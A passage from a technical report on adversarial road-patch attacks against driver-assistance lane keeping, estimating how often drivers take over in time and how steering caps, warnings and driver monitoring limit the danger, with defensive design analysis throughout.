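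Condon also describes a June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla ran into a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but NTSB investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. Drivers' accounts are not enough to establish what the automation was doing.

### Crashes caused by a deliberate attack

The investigators attributed none of these crashes to someone altering the road to mislead the car. This is only weak evidence that no such crash has happened, because the investigations cover a small set of US cases that did not come from a systematic search of crash records, and the investigators were looking mainly at driver attention and the limits of the technology. NHTSA also classed 131 of its 956 crashes as indeterminate.

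An attack might be hard to recognise afterwards. Investigators of the Mountain View crash had the car's logs and explanations from Tesla's engineers, but could not determine exactly why the car turned. A patch that looks like a road repair might go unnoticed, and an attacker could remove it before anyone inspected the site. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that US rules do not require cars to record any data about how their automation was operating.

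### The missing denominator

Crash records show that driver takeover sometimes fails, but not how often, because a driver who steers back in time has no crash to report. The count of failures is also incomplete. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which the car had sent Tesla no crash data, partly because Tesla's cars mostly send it only when an airbag or similar device fires. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. In 2026, NTSB judged that NHTSA's data on crashes involving Level 2 systems were probably still incomplete.

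Dividing crashes by the miles driven with the system on would help, but it would not isolate the driver's contribution. For crashes that begin with a steering error,

crashes per mile = errors per mile × chance that the driver fails to correct one × chance that an uncorrected error causes a crash

Suppose every error that the driver fails to correct causes a crash, and there is one such crash per 5 million miles. The system could be making an error every 50,000 miles, with drivers missing 1% of them, or every 2.5 million miles, with drivers missing half. Both systems would have the same crash rate, but an attacker who can cause an error at will would succeed 50 times as often against the second.

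The denominator should therefore be the number of steering errors that needed correcting, including those that drivers corrected. Judging attacks would also require knowing how sharp each error was and how much time the driver had to correct it. Neither Tesla's published mileage figures nor NHTSA's crash files include this information. The MIT team's collection of Autopilot disengagements comes closer, but it misses errors that the driver never noticed.

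Even basic mileage data have been slow to arrive. In 2017, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with these systems on. By the time of its 2020 Mountain View report, NTSB had rated NHTSA's response unacceptable. Vehicle logs could help produce a better count. The Tesla's logs contained both of the driver's earlier corrections, and a manufacturer that collects such logs across its fleet could look for sudden steering commands followed by a driver's correction. It would still need video or map data to tell a real error from a driver changing their mind.

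## Estimating how often takeover would succeed

Crash records don't give a success rate for driver takeover, but time budgets, response times and attention can be combined into a rough one. The calculation divides driving time into attention states, such as watching the road or looking at a phone, and adds up the chance of a timely response in each:

chance of a timely takeover = sum over all states of (share of time in the state × chance that the response comes within the time budget)

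A driver reaches a patch on the road at an arbitrary moment, so the chance of being in a given state at that moment equals the share of driving time spent in that state. An attacker can shift these shares a little by choosing an empty straight stretch of road. The formula covers only timing, so it somewhat overestimates success by including drivers who steer back soon enough but too hard.

### Why an average response time is not enough

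The average response time alone can mislead about how often takeover would succeed. In the earlier example at 108 km/h, the driver must respond within 1.3 seconds to keep the car within 2.5 metres of its path. Supervising drivers in the crosswind experiment cited by Paula and colleagues responded after 1.27 seconds on average, but the standard deviation was 0.61 seconds. With that much spread, nearly 40% of supervising drivers would respond too late. Staying in the lane requires a response within 0.7 seconds, and about 15% of drivers would manage that even though the average is far longer.

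These percentages assume that response times follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve with a long tail on the slow side, which fits the pattern found in takeover studies. A symmetrical bell curve would give 53% instead of 62% for the 2.5-metre limit and 18% instead of 15% for the lane line.

A track test shows the same problem with real drivers. In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich had 20 people supervise Tesla's Autopilot for half an hour as it followed another car at up to 60 km/h. The car in front then swerved around a stationary target. One criterion for passing was that the drivers' minimum times to collision average more than 1 second. The group passed with an average of 1.26 seconds, although half the drivers fell below 1 second and three hit the target. None of the 19 people who drove the same car manually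 fell below 1 second or hit the target.

### Two worked examples

Both examples use the false curve from the earlier calculation (k = 0.002 per metre), a car centred in a 3.6-metre lane and a correction of 3 m/s². At 45 km/h, the driver must start correcting within 2.1 seconds to stay in the lane and within 3.8 seconds to keep the drift under 2.5 metres. At 108 km/h, the limits are 0.7 and 1.3 seconds.

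| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of a watching driver | Mean 1.27 s, standard deviation 0.61 s | Measured in a simulator |
| Shape of the distribution | Lognormal | Assumed |
| Time with eyes away from the road | 10% | Assumed, the middle of the 3–17% estimate |
| Division of that time | Half in looks of about 1 s, half in looks of about 3 s | Share of long looks measured, lengths assumed |
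| Response when looking away | Begins only when the driver looks back | Assumed |
| Sharpness of the false curve | 0.002 per metre | Inferred from simulated patch attacks |
| Strength of the correction | 3 m/s² | Assumed |

An attack is equally likely to begin at any point while the driver is looking away. A driver who looks away for 3 seconds therefore looks back 0 to 3 seconds after the attack begins, and then needs time to respond. The table gives the chance of a timely response in each state.

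| Driver's state | Share of time | 45 km/h, lane line | 45 km/h, 2.5 m | 108 km/h, lane line | 108 km/h, 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 90% | 90% | over 99% | 15% | 62% |
| In a short look away | 5% | 72% | 99% | 2% | 26% |
| In a long look away | 5% | 28% | 83% | 1% | 9% |
| **All driving** | 100% | **86%** | **99%** | **14%** | **58%** |

For the last column, the sum is 0.90 × 62% + 0.05 × 26% + 0.05 × 9% = 58%.

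The 86% estimate for staying in the lane at town speed is probably too high. Many local roads have 2.7-metre lanes, which cut the time budget to 1.3 seconds and the estimate to 56%. The drift at this speed is also gentle, and the response model of Mole and colleagues gives a slower average response of 1.8 seconds, which lowers the estimate for the wider road to 64%. With both the narrower lane and the slower response, the estimate falls to 24%. The estimate for staying within 2.5 metres hardly depends on the response model, because almost 4 seconds is enough for nearly everyone who is watching.

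### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | 45 km/h, lane line | 45 km/h, 2.5 m | 108 km/h, lane line | 108 km/h, 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 99% | 14% | 58% |
| Eyes away 3% of the time | 89% | 99% | 15% | 61% |
| Eyes away 17% of the time | 83% | 98% | 13% | 54% |
| Half of drivers need 0.44 s more to reach the wheel | 80% | 98% | 7% | 42% |
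| Surprise delays every driver by 1 s | 40% | 95% | 0% | under 1% |
| False curve a quarter as sharp | 99% | about 100% | 76% | 97% |

How often drivers look away has little effect on the estimate. Even if every driver always watched the road, the estimate for staying within 2.5 metres on the motorway would rise only from 58% to 62%. This is because the driver is already looking ahead in most attacks, and many of those drivers take over too slowly.

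The delay caused by surprise matters far more. A one-second delay leaves almost no chance of a timely takeover on the motorway, and a half-second delay reduces the 58% to 21%. This delay is also one of the least certain inputs. The one-second figure comes from drivers who were asked to take over, and the drivers in the crosswind experiment may already have been surprised, in which case adding a second counts the same delay twice. But some delay seems likely for drivers who are looking ahead while thinking about something else, or who expect the car to correct itself.

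The sharpness of the attack has a similarly large effect, although the table overstates it. With the gentler curve at 108 km/h, Mole's response model gives a 64% chance of staying in the lane instead of 76%.

The row for reaching the wheel uses the delay that Paula and colleagues measured, and may be too pessimistic for cars that track the driver's gaze. *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a report commissioned by the German carmakers' association (VDA), found that hands-free driving did not lengthen intervention times at the system's limits. Its explanation is that gaze monitoring can keep drivers involved enough to make up for the physical delay.

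### A simulation with a driver in the loop

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, by Cheng Chen and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to estimate how many accidents a driver would prevent. The researchers connected openpilot 0.9.7 to the driving simulator MetaDrive and added a rule-based driver and automatic emergency braking.

In every run, the car cruised at 50 mph towards a slower vehicle, starting 60 or 230 metres behind it. Across six traffic scenarios, the vehicle ahead kept a steady speed, changed speed or stopped suddenly, another car cut in, or one of two vehicles ahead changed lanes.

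Chen and colleagues did not draw patches on the simulated road. They changed the output of openpilot's neural network by amounts taken from earlier attack studies:

- Curvature attack: an error in the path openpilot wanted to follow, equivalent to up to 10 degrees of steering, while the car crossed the patch area.
- Distance attack: an error of 10 to 38 metres in the distance to the vehicle ahead, imitating a patch on its rear.
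- Mixed attack: both errors.

Each attack had 120 runs, ten for every combination of scenario and starting distance. Leaving the lane counted as an accident, even if the car hit nothing. Without intervention, all 360 runs ended in an accident.

The simulated driver steered back to the centre of the lane after a lane departure warning, or when the car came within 0.5 metres of a lane line. The driver braked after a collision warning, or in response to unexpected acceleration, excessive speed, a short following distance or a car cutting in. The driver responded to each trigger after a fixed reaction time. This table shows the share of accidents that the driver prevented without help from other safety systems.

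| Reaction time | Curvature attack | Distance attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.5% | 53.3% | 70.8% |
| 1.5 s | 55.8% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| 2.0 s | 58.1% | 55.0% | 68.3% |
| 2.5 s | 48.3% | 40.0% | 69.2% |
| 3.0 s | 52.5% | 43.3% | 60.8% |
| 3.5 s | 40.0% | 41.7% | 53.3% |

Other safeguards gave mixed results. In this table, the driver always reacts after 2.5 seconds. "Command limits" are openpilot's checks that block commands outside a safe range.

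| Safeguard | Curvature attack | Distance attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 48.3% | 40.0% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.8% | 45.0% | 38.3% |
| Emergency braking alone, using the attacked data | 40.0% | 19.2% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking alone, with its own sensor | 40.8% | 100% | 41.7% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with its own sensor | 53.3% | 100% | 51.7% |
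| Machine-learning controller | 40.0% | 32.5% | 23.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on lane centering are hard to counter but that an alert driver improves the chances of countering them. They also found that, with the driver, command limits and emergency braking all active, cutting road friction by half made little difference to the prevention rate for the curvature attack, but cutting friction by three quarters reduced the rate to 18.3%.

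### How far to trust those percentages

The clearest result is the advantage of a 1.0-second reaction. If the 120 runs were independent, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates would have a margin of about 13. The drop from 77.5% to 55.8% exceeds that margin, but the variations between 1.5 and 3.0 seconds fall within it, so there is no reason to think drivers do better at 3.0 seconds than at 2.5.

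The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 120 runs cover only 12 set-ups, each repeated ten times. If repeats of a set-up tend to end the same way, the 120 runs contain little more information than 12 would. At least one cell also seems to have fewer than 120 runs, because no whole number of runs out of 120 gives the reported 58.11% at 2.0 seconds, although 43 out of 74 would.

Each percentage in the reaction-time table is the share of runs in which a simulated driver with a given reaction time avoided an accident, not the share of drivers who would avoid one. For example, a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time avoided an accident in 48.3% of runs. Reaction time is measured from the trigger, after the car has begun to drift, so a reaction time of 1.0 second here is a slower response than 1.0 second measured from the start of the error.

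The trigger is questionable because, even without an attack, openpilot came within 0.5 metres of a lane line in four of the six scenarios. The simulated driver could therefore begin to react during normal driving, perhaps before the attack started. The injected error changed openpilot's planned path but apparently not its detected lane lines, so a lane departure warning could still work. A real patch that moves the detected lines might suppress that warning, and the driver could then react too late.

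A larger problem is that braking may have prevented many of the accidents the driver is credited with preventing. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the driver prevented 58 of the 120 accidents in the curvature attack. The driver steered in 50 runs and braked in 36. Since every run without intervention ended in an accident, braking alone must have prevented at least 8 of the 58 and steering alone at least 22. Either could have prevented the other 28.

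Emergency braking prevented 40% of these accidents without any steering. Chen and colleagues explain that the car accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left the lane. A driver who reacted after 3.5 seconds also prevented 40%. At that delay, the driver may have done little more than stop behind the other vehicle, although the paper does not report braking and steering separately for that reaction time.

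Results from the mixed attack support this suspicion. The mixed attack includes the curvature error, so its accidents should be harder to prevent than those from the curvature attack alone. Yet a driver reacting after 2.5 seconds prevented 69.2% of them, compared with 48.3% under the curvature attack. The driver also braked in 64% of runs, compared with 30%, presumably because the false distance made the car behave in ways that triggered the braking rules. On an empty road, nothing ahead would prompt the driver or the car to brake, so prevention rates could be much lower.

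Combining the driver with other safeguards lowered the prevention rate in the mixed attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to emergency braking overriding the driver, but that does not explain the lowest rate for any combination that included the driver, 38.3%, which occurred with command limits and no emergency braking.

Chen's simulation is therefore good evidence that a reaction time of about 1 second is much better than a longer one, but weak evidence for any particular success rate. Its 48.3% is close to the 58% in the worked example only by coincidence. The two figures measure different things and should not be combined.

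### The missing experiment

An experiment could measure how often takeover succeeds, which would replace the estimate. Ordinary drivers would supervise a lane-centering system until they were used to it, and then the car would steer, without warning, along the false path that a realistic patch produces. No published study appears to have done this, although several come close.

Garbacik and colleagues tested sudden steering torque, but a jolt feels different from smoothly following a false lane. Witt and colleagues tested drifts on a real highway, but only with attentive drivers. The drivers in Paula's study were unprepared, but their car ran wide on a tight bend instead of following a false lane. The participants in the patch and shadow studies looked at images or videos instead of driving.

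Researchers have also used simulators to test how drivers respond to cyberattacks on targets other than lane keeping. Colorado State University's *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?* describes attacks that disguised a stop sign, switched a traffic light rapidly between red and green, flashed the dashboard, and shone a bright light at the windscreen. Some drivers took over, while others left the automation on and had collisions. In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, Parker, Zhang and colleagues tested whether training or warning messages changed how drivers responded to unexpected attacks. In *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily than drivers given placebo training. The results suggest that training helps, but most drivers who encounter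 a road patch will not have been trained.

Logs from ordinary cars are not a full substitute, because normal steering can look like a correction. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), an analysis of logs from production lane-keeping systems, initially found that drivers responded four to five times as often after certain periods without a warning, but most of the difference turned out to come from drivers steering through turns.

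In the missing experiment, each driver should face only one attack, because a second would no longer be a surprise. The researchers should record where the driver's eyes and hands were when the error began, and how far the car strayed. Comparing a town road with a motorway, and a sharp false curve with a gentle one, would test the inputs that matter most. With 100 drivers in each condition, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the 58% success rate estimated for the motorway from the 21% that would result if surprise delayed drivers by another half second.

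## Limiting the steering and warning the driver

In the estimates above, how sharply the car turned mattered far more than how often drivers looked away. Even when an attacker controls the curve that the camera detects, the car's designers can limit how much of it the steering follows. This limit, called steering authority, is the most torque, steering rate or lateral acceleration that the system may command. A tight limit gives the driver more time to respond, and a good warning could help the driver respond sooner.

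### How openpilot limits its steering

comma.ai requires that openpilot never change the car's path too quickly for the driver to react safely. Safety code enforces such rules on the panda, which *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes as a real-time bridge between openpilot and the car. The panda has no view of the road. It can block a command that is too strong, but it can't tell a false bend from a real one.

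comma.ai also tries to stop other people from loosening the limits. Its *Safety* page forbids modified versions of openpilot from weakening the "excessive actuation checks", and any version that changes the safety code must still pass the full set of safety tests. The company bans violators from its servers. It takes the limits themselves from two international standards, of which ISO 11270 covers steering.

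### What the standards allow

ISO's standard for lane-keeping assistance, *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), is now marked for revision. It limits the lateral acceleration that the system may cause to 3 m/s². It also recommends that lateral jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, average no more than 5 m/s³ over any half second.

UN Regulation 79, the regulation for approving steering systems, sets the same two numbers. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 90/01* reproduces the text of its 03 series of amendments. Manufacturers declare their own cap for each speed range, and the system must keep the car inside its lane markings on any bend that needs less than this. For cars, the declared cap must fall within these limits:

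| Speed | Lowest cap allowed | Highest cap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10–60 km/h | 0 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 60–100 km/h | 0.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.8 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Over 130 km/h | 0.3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

Because the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ is an average over half a second, a system could jump straight to 2.5 m/s² without exceeding it, then rise to 3 m/s². The car would move one metre sideways in 0.88 seconds, which may be where comma.ai's figure of 0.9 seconds comes from. The driver would have less than 0.6 seconds to respond and stay in the lane, as in the earlier calculation for that figure.

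If the acceleration instead built up evenly at 5 m/s³, the driver would have 0.78 seconds to respond. With the response times used in the earlier estimate, only 6% to 20% of attentive drivers would respond in time. A car can therefore meet both standards and still leave its lane before most attentive drivers correct it.

### What a tighter cap gains and what it costs

The next table shows the effect of lowering the cap for a car travelling at 108 km/h. It assumes that the attack reaches the cap at once, and it uses the same response times. The last two columns show the drawback on a flat road, where a bend of radius R needs a lateral acceleration of v²/R.

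| Cap | Latest response to stay in lane | Watching drivers in time | Latest response to stay within 2.5 m | Watching drivers in time | Tightest bend at 108 km/h | Top speed on a 250 m bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | 3% | 0.9 s | 31% | 300 m | 99 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 0.7 s | 12% | 1.2 s | 56% | 450 m | 80 km/h |
| 1 m/s² | 1.05 s | 42% | 1.9 s | 88% | 900 m | 57 km/h |
| 0.8 m/s² | 1.2 s | 54% | 2.2 s | 93% | 1,125 m | 51 km/h |

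The improvement in the percentages is probably too optimistic, because drivers respond more slowly to gentler drifts, as Mole and colleagues found.

UN Regulation 79 also allows the system to exceed its declared cap by 40% for up to 2 seconds, which is long enough to cover most of a patch attack. A car with a declared cap of 0.8 m/s² could therefore reach 1.12 m/s², which would reduce the share of watching drivers who keep it in the lane from 54% to 36%.

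Limiting the steering also makes it harder for a car to stay in its lane in bends. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two Level 2 cars in right-hand bends on a test track in Chengdu, China. One car left its lane on a 500-metre bend at 120 km/h, which needs 2.2 m/s² of lateral acceleration, and on a 250-metre bend at 90 km/h, which needs 2.5 m/s². The other car stayed in its lane in both tests and left it only on the 250-metre bend at 120 km/h, which needs 4.4 m/s², more than either standard lets a system command. The paper doesn't give the cars' steering limits, so late detection of the bend may also have contributed.

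A car that runs wide on ordinary bends exposes its driver to much the same danger as an attack, and far more often. Designers can prevent this by making the car slow down before the bend. In 2019 AVERE, a European electric-vehicle association, proposed letting cars change speed in bends during the approval test, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019). A steering cap that depends on speed also helps, because fast roads mostly have gentle bends.

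Some regulators have supported a higher limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) describes an AVERE proposal to raise the maximum lateral acceleration to 4 m/s² up to 60 km/h, falling to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, except in heavy rain or near-freezing weather. At 60 km/h, the higher limit would let a car follow a bend of 69 metres radius instead of 93, and would shorten the driver's in-lane budget by about a tenth of a second. The European Commission, South Korea and the UK supported the change, but Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had concerns, and the working group remained divided. The Dutch expert blamed the handling problems behind the proposal on the manufacturer's design choices.

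At the same session, the UK proposed letting a system exceed the cap when the car cannot otherwise hold its lane, for example on a tightening curve (GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as superseded). This exception would have been bad for security because a false curve looks like a tightening curve to the software, so the system could exceed the cap just when the driver needs it.

A cap on maximum steering does not help when an attack makes the car steer too little. The shadow attack that sent the car straight on at a bend required no sideways acceleration. A jerk limit helps somewhat in this case, because it makes the wheel straighten more slowly.

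### Slower steering and lower speeds

A tighter jerk limit restricts the car's normal steering less than a tighter cap on acceleration. If the system may still reach 3 m/s² but must build up to it at 2 m/s³ instead of 5, the driver has up to 1.12 seconds to respond and keep the car in its lane, instead of 0.78. The share of attentive drivers who respond in time rises from 20% to 48%. The car can follow the same bends as before, but it takes 1.5 seconds to reach 3 m/s² instead of 0.6. At 108 km/h it travels 45 metres in that time instead of 18, so it has to start turning earlier. It would also be slower to correct for a gust of wind, or to steer back once the true lines are in the camera's view again.

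Designers can limit the steering rate, but a fixed limit allows more jerk as speed rises. Based on Sato and colleagues' figures for a single bad frame, openpilot's limit of 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second allows a jerk of about 4.8 m/s³ at 72 km/h and 10.8 m/s³ at 108 km/h. On its own, this limit keeps jerk within the standards only up to about 73 km/h. To keep the jerk constant, the allowed steering rate must fall in inverse proportion to the square of speed.

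Another option is to lower the system's top operating speed. Against the false curve from the earlier examples (0.002 per metre), lowering it from 108 to 90 km/h raises the share of drivers watching the road who stay within 2.5 metres from 62% to 80%. A 50-kilometre trip takes five or six minutes longer with the system on. If the attacker can make the false curve sharp enough to reach the steering cap at either speed, the driver gains no time, but a crash would involve about 30% less energy.

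Limiting lane keeping to low speeds would also make it unavailable on the roads where drivers most want it. ISO requires lane-keeping systems to work between 72 and 108 km/h, so a system restricted to town speeds would not meet the standard.

### How hard the driver has to push

Under UN Regulation 79, a driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. On a 38-centimetre wheel, that force produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres. In the track test by Garbacik and colleagues, drivers with a hand on the wheel could recover from added torque of up to 1.7 newton-metres. The two torques aren't directly comparable, because the first is the most effort a driver should need to override the system and the second is the size of a sudden fault. But a driver who can comfortably apply 50 newtons on purpose may not do so promptly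 when the wheel moves unexpectedly.

ISO requires that turning the wheel override the system, but its clause on driver controls does not specify how much force this should take. It also requires the system's steering to fade out smoothly when the system leaves its active state. If the resistance disappeared suddenly, a driver who was pushing hard could turn the wheel too far. But the fade also leaves a little of the false steering in place for a moment.

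If the override is very light, an accidental nudge can switch automated steering off, as happened in 111 of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed. A system that yields to a light push and then resumes, with a clear signal each time, avoids much of this problem. After an attack, though, it should not resume while the false lane is still in view.

### Would the limits have stopped the measured attacks?

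A car that obeyed the standards could have hit the barrier as soon as the attacked car did in Sato and colleagues' highway simulation. The barrier was 0.76 metres away, and the attacked car reached it in 0.97 seconds. A car steering as hard as the standards permit would drift that far in 0.77 to 0.99 seconds. Sato and colleagues do not report the sideways acceleration of the attacked cars, so it is unclear whether this one exceeded the cap. If its acceleration was constant, it was about 1.6 m/s², well under the cap, but if it grew steadily, it reached about 4.8 m/s² by the end, which is over the cap.

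Two other cases show more clearly that steering limits can fail to prevent a crash. The Tesla in Mountain View turned towards the gore at 1.2 m/s², 40% of the permitted maximum. In the real-car test, openpilot's steering limits presumably worked as usual, because they act after lane detection, but the car still hit the boxes every time. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, command limits also did not help the driver prevent more accidents in the steering attack.

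I think openpilot's rule is sound in principle but isn't met in practice. "Too quickly for the driver to safely react" is undefined until someone chooses a response time, and 0.9 seconds per metre is too short for an average driver to stay in the lane. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that a system must give the driver time to perceive and respond, which can take tens of seconds in complicated situations. A steering error is much simpler, but allowing enough time for 90% of watching drivers still means allowing about 2.1 seconds on the earlier assumptions.

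The cap would have to be about 0.3 m/s² to give those drivers time to stay in the lane. At 108 km/h, a car with that cap could not follow a bend with a radius below about 2,850 metres, and UN Regulation 79 would not allow a cap that low at that speed. A cap of 0.9 m/s² would be enough to keep the car within 2.5 metres. A steering limit can therefore make the rule true where there is a wide shoulder beside the lane, but not where there is a barrier.

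### Warnings that depend on the same lane detection

A lane departure warning compares the car's position with the detected lane lines. If an attack bends the detected lines, the car appears to be in the middle of its lane while it drives out of the real one. In the real-car test by Sato and colleagues, the warning did not go off because it used the same incorrect lane lines as the steering.

The warning that UN Regulation 79 requires has the same weakness. The car must give a visual warning and a sound or vibration when the system has reached its declared limit, the driver is not steering, and a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking. A system that locates the marking in the wrong place can't detect when the tyre crosses it. Even a correct warning at that point would come too late to keep the car in its lane.

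The rules on fault warnings don't guarantee that the driver will be warned of an attack. UN Regulation 79 requires the car to signal any non-mechanical fault that impairs the steering, and the ISO standard requires it to tell the driver when a failure makes lane keeping unavailable. But the ISO definition of a failure excludes temporary drops in performance, such as those caused by bad lane markings, so a car that meets the standard need not warn the driver when a patch makes it misread the lane.

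The Camry's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were Toyota's own systems, separate from openpilot, and the attack did not affect their data. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic braking never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota made it very conservative, since the owner's manual limits it to situations where a collision is extremely likely.

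At 45 km/h, the car travels less than 6 metres in 0.46 seconds. Even if hard braking (7 m/s²) had begun at the moment of the warning, the car would have hit the boxes at about 31 km/h. The boxes stood beside the lane and came into the car's path only after it had begun to veer, so a system that monitors the road straight ahead will tend to detect this kind of collision late. Radar may also detect cardboard less easily than a truck or a concrete barrier, so the test is not a fair measure of how often automatic braking would help in traffic.

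### Half a second before the line

Warnings can come too late even when nobody is attacking the car. Neither of the cars that Li and colleagues tested issued a takeover request, so the researchers counted lane departure warnings as requests. In the bends where the cars left their lanes, one car warned the driver 0.48 to 0.79 seconds before departure, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both cars switched off their lane-keeping functions when the warning came, so drivers lost the assistance just as they were asked to take over.

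The study also describes a similar crash from October 2022. A car was leaving a highway at 111 km/h on a curved ramp when its steering assistance switched off, 2.4 seconds before it hit the guardrail. The car gave no warning, and the driver began to brake and steer 0.75 seconds before impact.

Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds for a lateral takeover. I would not use that number as a design target. They obtained it by adding the shortest warning, 0.47 seconds, to 1.40 seconds, the average time that their test drivers left before a collision with a stationary obstacle. Neither figure measures how long a driver needs to correct the steering. The warning times are more useful, although they come from two cars and are averages of three runs per bend.

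Warning drivers earlier would cause more false alarms. On the study's averages, the first car was drifting towards the line at about 0.36 metres per second when it gave its warning. To give the driver 1.3 seconds at that rate, it would have to give the warning 0.47 metres from the line. The second car came as close as 0.42 metres to the line on a bend that it followed successfully at 110 km/h, so a warning based only on distance would have been a false alarm there. A driver who hears such an alarm on every commute will probably learn to ignore it.

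### Checking the lane against something else

An independent sensor helps only if it measures what the attack has falsified. A radar that measures the distance to a truck does not measure where the lane goes. This is why a separate sensor for emergency braking defeated the distance attack in Chen and colleagues' simulation but hardly helped against the steering attack.

The car needs a second source of lane information to catch a false lane. Sato and colleagues discuss two options, lidar and detailed maps. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can pick out lane markings because they reflect the laser differently from the road surface, but in 2020 a unit typically cost at least $4,000. A detailed map could show that the road ahead is straight when the camera detects a bend. However, somebody would have to keep the map accurate, and errors in the car's estimated position could cause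 false alarms.

Filtering the camera image is cheaper, but it worked badly. The researchers tried five standard methods, including compressing the image, blurring it and adding noise. At settings that left normal driving unaffected, 99% to 100% of the attacks still succeeded.

Under UN Regulation 79, manufacturers tell the approval authority which inputs besides lane markings they use to determine the course of the lane, such as road edges, surrounding traffic or map data. The text on lane keeping does not require them to check the lane markings against these other inputs.

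When its sources disagree, the car could immediately sound an alarm asking the driver to take over. This should help a driver who would otherwise wait for the car to reach the line, but the driver still has to respond, and frequent false alarms would reduce the benefit. A gentler response would be to lower the steering cap until the disagreement ends. If the map shows a straight road and the camera reports a bend, a temporary cap of 0.8 m/s² instead of 3 would give the driver another 0.7 seconds to keep the car in its lane at 108 km/h. If the map is wrong and the bend is real, the car could still follow a gentle curve, but at that speed it would run wide on any bend with a radius below about 1,100 metres unless it also slowed down.

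## Monitoring the driver

Driver monitoring usually gives its first alert several seconds after the driver's attention lapses, while the fastest attacks take a car out of its lane in about one second. Against such attacks, monitoring can therefore help only before the swerve begins, by raising the share of time that drivers spend ready to respond.

### What the sensors measure

The cheapest method uses a torque sensor in the steering system to measure how hard something is twisting the wheel. The software treats a small twist as evidence that a hand is on the wheel. It may therefore miss a hand that rests on the rim without turning it, and it can mistake a weight hung on one side of the wheel for a hand.

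A capacitive steering wheel has electrodes under the rim's cover. A hand changes the electric field around them, so the car can detect a light touch even when the driver isn't turning the wheel. This avoids many false alarms, but it can't detect where the driver is looking.

Cabin cameras usually light the driver's face with infrared, and software estimates from the images where the head and eyes are pointing. A camera can't track the driver if something blocks its view, and one that sees only the face can't tell whether the driver's hands are free.

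IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes how 14 systems handled such gaps. Engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, and had the driver look down and take their hands off the wheel. In hands-free cars, the driver also held a foam block about the size of a phone. No system passed every check. Ford's systems alerted the driver immediately when the lens or face was covered but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's system did not respond to a covered lens or face, and Mercedes-Benz's had no driver camera, though both detected when the driver's hands were off the wheel.

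These sensors also cannot detect whether the driver understands the traffic situation or the system's capabilities, as Wiggerich points out.

### The first alert comes too late

Alerts typically begin with an icon or message, add a sound, and then add a vibration or a pulse of the brakes. If the driver still doesn't respond, some cars slow down and prevent the automation from being restarted on that trip. To meet the IIHS criteria, a system must give a visual alert together with a sound or vibration within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. It must add a third kind of alert or begin to slow the car within 20 seconds, and must be slowing it within 35.

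The table compares some of these delays with the time budgets for the false curve in the earlier examples.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Latest response that stays within 2.5 m at 108 km/h | 1.3 s |
| Latest response that stays within 2.5 m at 45 km/h | 3.8 s |
| First alerts from Lexus Teammate, driver looking away with both hands full | 4 s |
| First visual and audible alerts from Nissan's hands-on ProPILOT Assist | about 6 s |
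| Latest first alert that IIHS accepts | 10 s |
| Average first alert from three Tesla Model 3s in 2020, hands off at 70 mph | just over 30 s |

The time budgets start when the steering error begins, and the alert times start when the driver's lapse begins. An alert could therefore sound by chance just as the car swerves and act as a takeover request, but designers cannot rely on that.

Even the fastest alert in the table comes too late to shorten most glances. The earlier success estimates assumed that long looks away last 3 seconds, so a 4-second alert would never go off. If a stricter system limited every look away to 2 seconds, the estimated chance of staying within 2.5 metres at 108 km/h would rise from 58% to about 59%, and the chance of staying in the lane at 45 km/h would rise by less than two percentage points.

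Monitoring can help more with long lapses in attention, such as when a driver plays a game or falls asleep. Those drivers could miss even a gradual drift on a road with plenty of room, which an alert driver would easily correct.

### What drivers learn from reminders

Drivers can learn to respond to an alert without becoming more attentive. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring steering torque.

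The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every 3 miles. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. They usually nudged the wheel within about 3 seconds of a warning. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended with Autopilot locking the driver out. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

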